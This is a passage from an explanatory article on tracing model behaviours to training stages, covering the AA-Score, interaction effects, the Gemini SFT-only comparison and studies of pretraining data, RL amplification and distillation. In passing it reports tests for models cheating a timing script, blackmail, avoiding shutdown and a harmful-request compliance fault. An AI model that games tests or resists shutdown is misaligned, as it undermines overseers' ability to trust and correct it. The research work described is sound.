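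Shapley values always add up to the total, but they are 20 and 20 in two cases that call for different repairs. When the behaviour needs both stages, changing either one fixes it. When either is enough, the developer has to change both. A fourth number separates the cases:

$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{SFT})-v(\text{RL})+v(\text{neither}).$$

This interaction is 40 when both stages are needed, −40 when either is enough, and 0 when their effects are independent. Calculating it requires a result for every combination of stages, which means four results for two stages and eight for three.

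Such experiments exist, though mostly for abilities rather than faults. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) takes a pretraining checkpoint and trains copies of it with RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. Together with the untouched checkpoint, these copies fill all four rows of the first table. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises findings that show the effect of RL depends on the training before it. RL after SFT tends to concentrate a model's answers on fewer possibilities, while RL applied directly can improve both its first attempt and its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. A checkpoint with better SFT scores can also end up weaker after identical RL.

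In a simplified mathematical model of training, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that wrong labels in the SFT data do less lasting damage after more pretraining. If that holds for language models, the same faulty teacher responses could do more lasting damage to a student with less pretraining.

### Estimating the effect of a stage without retraining

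Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the effect of leaving out a stage from the records of a single training run. Their measure, the AA-Score (for accountability attribution), asks how the final model would differ if training had skipped every update in a stage $S$ and carried out all the others. Let $\gamma(x,\theta)$ be the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the right answer for test input $x$. After $K$ updates, the effect of the stage is

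$$\tau_S=\gamma(x,\theta_K)-\gamma\big(x,\theta_K^{\text{without }S}\big).$$

The calculation begins with how far each update moved the weights. It assumes stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a training rule that keeps a running total of past gradients, called the velocity $v$, and moves the weights along it. Skipping update $t$ therefore changes two things:

$$w_{t+1}=\begin{pmatrix}\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\\ v_{t+1}-v_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

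As in unrolled differentiation, each later update $k$ then multiplies this difference by a matrix:

$$w_{k+1}=M_k w_k,\qquad M_k=\begin{pmatrix}I-\eta_k(H_k+\lambda I)&-\eta_k\mu I\\ H_k+\lambda I&\mu I\end{pmatrix}.$$

$H_k$ and $\eta_k$ are again the Hessian and the learning rate, $\mu$ is the share of the velocity that carries over, and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Let $E_t$ be the part of the difference that concerns the weights at the end of training. The score adds up these differences over the stage and multiplies the total by the gradient for the test input:

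$$\hat\tau_S=\nabla_\theta\gamma(x,\theta_K)^{\top}\sum_{t\in S}E_t.$$

In the one-weight example of unrolled differentiation, each later update multiplied an earlier effect by 0.8. If an update raises the weight by 0.5, the next three updates shrink that effect to 0.256. If the log-probability of the right answer rises by 1.5 per unit of weight, the score is 0.384, so the update made that answer about one and a half times as probable. The $E_t$ don't depend on the test input, so testing another question takes only a new gradient and a multiplication.

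Zhang and colleagues first tried the score on handwritten digits. They trained a small network on images without any 4s, then inserted a single 4 at step 30. According to the score, that step was the most helpful for recognising the 4. It also helped with a different 4 and slightly hurt recognition of a 9, which looks similar to a 4.

They then trained models in three stages, each on different data, retrained them without one of the stages, and compared the scores with the actual changes across test inputs. The table shows the correlations.

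| Task and model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs (ResNet-18) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments (Gemma 3) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays (DenseNet-121) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The AA-Score did better than DVEmb in eight of these nine tests. DVEmb is an earlier method for tracing the effects of single training examples, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to trace the effects of training stages.

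The score also helped locate an unwanted association between blonde hair and gender. The two are correlated in the photographs, so a model that should learn hair colour may learn gender instead. Zhang and colleagues divided a training run into ten parts and retrained without the two that scored highest for gender. The log-probability of the correct gender fell by 0.113, whereas it rose by 0.086 when they skipped the lowest-scoring part.

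### What the estimate leaves out

The correlations compare test inputs within one stage, so they show whether the score identifies the questions that the stage helped most. Comparing two stages requires knowing the size of each stage's effect. The correlations don't show whether the score gets that size right, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged.

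A small calculation shows how wrong the estimated size can be. Suppose a weight starts at 0, and each of ten updates moves it 20% of the remaining distance to 1. It ends at $1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$, so skipping the whole stage would change it by 0.89. Skipping one update changes it by only 0.027, because the other updates make up most of the difference. Ten such effects add up to 0.27, less than a third of the true effect. This is the same problem as in the "either enough" case, but with updates instead of stages. The published proof of the method's error bound uses a slightly different estimate, which ignores how later updates in the stage compensate for a skipped one and would be exact here.

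That bound still shows where a first-order approximation, one that treats every change as small, is likely to fail:

$$|\tau_S-\hat\tau_S|\le\frac{L_\gamma D_S^2}{2}\,e^{2\eta\Lambda(K-k_0)}.$$

$D_S$ is the total size of the stage's updates, $k_0$ the step where it starts, $\eta$ the highest learning rate and $\Lambda$ a measure of how strongly training magnifies small differences. $L_\gamma$ depends mainly on how quickly the curvature of the loss changes. The bound quadruples when the total size of the updates doubles, and grows exponentially with the number of steps after the stage begins. Short, late stages should therefore be easiest to assess, and pretraining hardest. The photographs fit this pattern, but for the X-rays the last stage had the lowest correlation.

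The published formula also covers only one training rule. Developers commonly train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size of each weight according to its past gradients, so $M_k$ would have to track those adjustments too. The method needs gradients and optimiser records from every step it assesses, and a developer who downloaded the starting weights doesn't have them. In the published timings on language models, the calculation took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as training. The largest model had 410 million weights, of which training changed only 788,000 adapter weights. Zhang and colleagues call the method's use on large models an open question.

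Reinforcement learning raises another difficulty, because the AA-Score holds the data of later stages fixed, but in RL the current model generates that data. Suppose 20% of a student's rollouts after SFT contain a phrase that happens to increase the reward, and RL raises this to 60%. Suppose also that without SFT the student would never produce the phrase, so RL couldn't reinforce it and the rate would stay at zero. The true effect of SFT is then 60 percentage points. If the calculation reuses the old rollouts, the student without SFT still trains on text containing the phrase and might reach 45%, which would put the estimated effect of SFT at only 15 points. The retraining tests also held later data fixed, so they couldn't have revealed this error.

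### What happened when Google DeepMind left out the later stages

Actually training a model without a stage avoids these approximations. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data and compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as RL.

The comparison used four kinds of test. The first presented dilemmas in single prompts and counted bad decisions and signs that the model had detected the test. The second measured refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones. The third checked whether the models cheated the timing script in a coding task that required them to speed up an algorithm. In the fourth, judge models checked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for trying its models.

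The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout, which the team had not expected. The team warned that other model families and future Gemini versions may differ.

This is good evidence that the later stages changed little on these tests once SFT was in place. It doesn't show that RL couldn't have produced the same behaviour, because removing RL also has no effect when either stage is enough on its own. It also doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from pretraining and how much from SFT. The later swaps of SFT responses partly addressed this by showing that date confusion and blackmail depended on which model had written the responses. Most of the tests scored answers to a single prompt, so they could have missed a change that appears only in long tasks. Many of the flags on user prompts were also probably false alarms.

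### Biases that appear in fine-tuning but depend on pretraining

Pretraining can determine the direction of a behaviour that appears only after SFT. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number. Each bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no systematic effect.

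Belief bias is the influence of prior beliefs on judgements about logic. On one measure of it, OLMo-7B went from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 afterwards, while T5-11B went from −0.03 to 0.50. Comparing the checkpoints would suggest that fine-tuning caused these changes. To test this, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own dataset and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. Most of the resulting OLMo models had a negative score, and most of the T5 models had a positive one.

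They grouped the models by base model and then by dataset, and computed a silhouette score across all 32 biases. The score is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 for groups with the same base model, 0.028 for groups with the same data and 0.014 for random groups. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also clustered by base model.

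The base model therefore mattered more than the dataset, although even 0.104 is a weak separation on a scale up to 1. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the result can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text. In the main experiment, the researchers trained small adapters instead of all the weights, which may have limited what fine-tuning could change. Even so, a developer who found one of these biases in a student could easily blame the teacher because the bias appeared during distillation, and then find that a new teacher didn't remove it.

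### Pretraining effects that later training reverses

Researchers can test the effect of pretraining more directly by varying the text about AI in the training data while keeping the model design fixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of this text. They then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

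| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before SFT |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents on misaligned AI | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents on aligned AI | 9% |

The added documents described situations like those in some of the questions. On questions without matching documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, and the model trained with aligned examples chose it 6% of the time. The documents about misaligned AI made no difference on these questions.

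All four models then went through the same SFT and preference optimisation. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about aligned AI. The effects of adding text to pretraining can therefore last through later stages. However, the model that had read about misaligned AI started out worse than the ordinary one but ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that heavy early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

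The effect of those documents changed direction after post-training, so their contribution can't be given as a single share. The published error bars reflect variation across eight ways of presenting each question, not across repeated training runs, each of which takes about 20,000 GPU-hours. A gap as wide as 34% versus 9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reversal is less certain.

Language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the added documents, so this is also a case where text from teacher models shaped a student through pretraining.

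### What reinforcement learning amplifies

RL can make an inherited habit dominant without having introduced it. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, mixed solutions from three teacher models into the pretraining data of small models. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral had written theirs as code, each in a recognisable format, and Llama 3.1 had used ordinary language. The researchers then applied RL on school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers.

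In one model with 150 million parameters, 62% of answers before RL followed Mixtral's format and 28% followed GPT-3.5's. Within one pass of RL over the problems, nearly all followed GPT-3.5's. Someone comparing checkpoints would attribute the dominance of GPT-3.5's format to RL, but RL could only strengthen a format that the pretraining data had supplied, so this is close to the "both needed" case.

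The mix of formats before RL was a poor predictor of the mix after it. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of Mixtral text in pretraining, the model started RL with a similar mix but ended up writing almost entirely in Mixtral's format, and it was less accurate than the first model. Models with a billion parameters usually answered in ordinary language. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some answers in a second format, so RL settings also affected how much of the original mix survived.

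The experiment used small models whose formats are easy to recognise, so it doesn't establish that RL amplifies traits such as blackmail in the same way. It does give a developer a reason to test the student's earlier checkpoints for a low rate of a behaviour, and to look for it in the pretraining data, before attributing the behaviour to the reward.

### Political stances and preference training

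For political stances, the SFT data can matter most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two public datasets and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. The share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on the other dataset, Alpaca, raised the share of neutral answers by one point and the share of supportive answers by 15. In both cases, the larger increase matched the most common stance in the dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat responses were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca responses were supportive.

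Preference optimisation on two common datasets then moved the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as minimal, although one algorithm, SimPO, shifted answers on climate change 27 points towards support. They traced the generally small effect to the data, where the preferred and rejected responses in most pairs took similar positions and differed mainly in style.

They therefore built 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting a position and one opposing it. Training on these pairs changed the model's stances, but the effect depended on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which penalises distance from the SFT model, left support for immigration almost unchanged whichever side it rewarded. SimPO raised support by 15 points when support was the preferred side. DPO strengthened a stance the SFT model already favoured, but moved the model only partway towards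 one it rarely expressed. A preference stage may therefore look harmless because the paired responses don't differ in the behaviour in question, or because the algorithm's settings keep the model close to its starting point.

Preference training on other data can introduce faults. Xiao and Aranguri showed that the compliance fault in Olmo 2 first appeared during DPO. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that DPO on two open preference datasets improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. These findings are compatible with the Gemini result, which concerns one company's models and training data.

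The experiments on cognitive biases and on political stances measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether pretraining or SFT matters more. Bhatia and colleagues set aside what pretraining contributes. A model can also copy a neutral answer directly from its training text, whereas a cognitive bias shows up only when someone compares answers to two versions of a question. SFT text plausibly has more influence on behaviour that can be copied this way, although neither study tested this.

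### A habit that moved from one stage to another

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that started with a reward and later appeared in SFT data. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1. A later rise with GPT-5.4 led OpenAI to investigate.

The first clue was an optional personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI then compared outputs from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

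The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's rollouts then became training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did.

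If someone had tested GPT-5.5 only after SFT and found the habit, SFT would have looked like its origin, even though the habit in the SFT examples came from a reward given to an earlier model. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. The account doesn't include a run of GPT-5.5 without the affected examples, or an estimate of how much of the habit came through the SFT data and how much through the model's own RL. The evidence for the reward's role is strong, but the SFT data's contribution is only plausible.

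### How distillation changes the label

Distillation can hide the original stage in the same way. Suppose a commercial teacher rarely took the shortcut of adding successive percentages until its provider rewarded brief answers in RL. A student trained on the teacher's responses would then learn the shortcut during distillation, even though it became common in the teacher during RL.

| Version of the student | Share of answers that add percentages |
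|---|---|
| Trained on responses from the finished teacher | 27% |
| Without SFT on the teacher's responses | 4% |
| Trained on responses from the teacher before its RL | 6% |

Skipping the student's SFT lowers the rate by 23 points, so SFT is responsible within the student's training. Training the student on responses from before the teacher's RL lowers it by 21 points, so the teacher's RL is also responsible. The two reductions shouldn't be added together, because the first test is about the student's training and the second is about the teacher's. The student's developer can run only the first test, because the provider doesn't offer the teacher's earlier checkpoint.

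The first result may be enough to repair this student, since the developer can replace the responses without knowing why the teacher wrote them. The second result matters when choosing a new teacher, because a different model whose provider also rewarded brevity might have the same shortcut, and so might the next version of the original teacher.

In some published training recipes, one stage passes on behaviour that another produced. The post-training survey by Zhao and colleagues describes pipelines in which SFT and RL produce a behaviour and distillation then transfers it to a cheaper student. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's SFT data include successful attempts from preliminary RL runs. Skipping Solar Open's main RL stage would therefore not remove everything that RL contributed.

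The order of stages also varies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes SFT data generated mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Three of the models received this SFT after RL, and two received it without an RL stage of their own. If the models learned from this data a habit that DeepSeek or Kimi had acquired through RL, it would count as an effect of SFT in all five.

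WildChat may be another case. Bhatia and colleagues think its neutral tone probably comes from GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers that resemble refusals. If GPT-3.5 acquired that tendency from OpenAI's preference training, then an effect attributed to SFT in the Llama student originated in the teacher's preference training. The experiments don't test where GPT-3.5 acquired the tendency.

The same could be true of Gemini, but this is an inference. In its study of filtering, Google DeepMind describes the examples in Gemini's SFT data as rollouts and calls the three traits it examined hereditary. If earlier models that had been through RL wrote some of those rollouts, RL could have created a trait that now reaches new Gemini models through SFT. Comparing SFT-only and production models can't show whether this happened, because the comparison removed RL only from the newest models. Google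 DeepMind does not claim that the traits began in RL.

An open teacher with published checkpoints, such as Olmo 2, would allow a direct test. A developer could generate responses to the same prompts from the checkpoints before and after DPO, train a separate copy of the student on each set, and compare how often the two copies show the compliance fault. If the copy trained on the post-DPO responses showed it more often, that would trace the fault to the teacher's preference training, even though the student itself had received only SFT.
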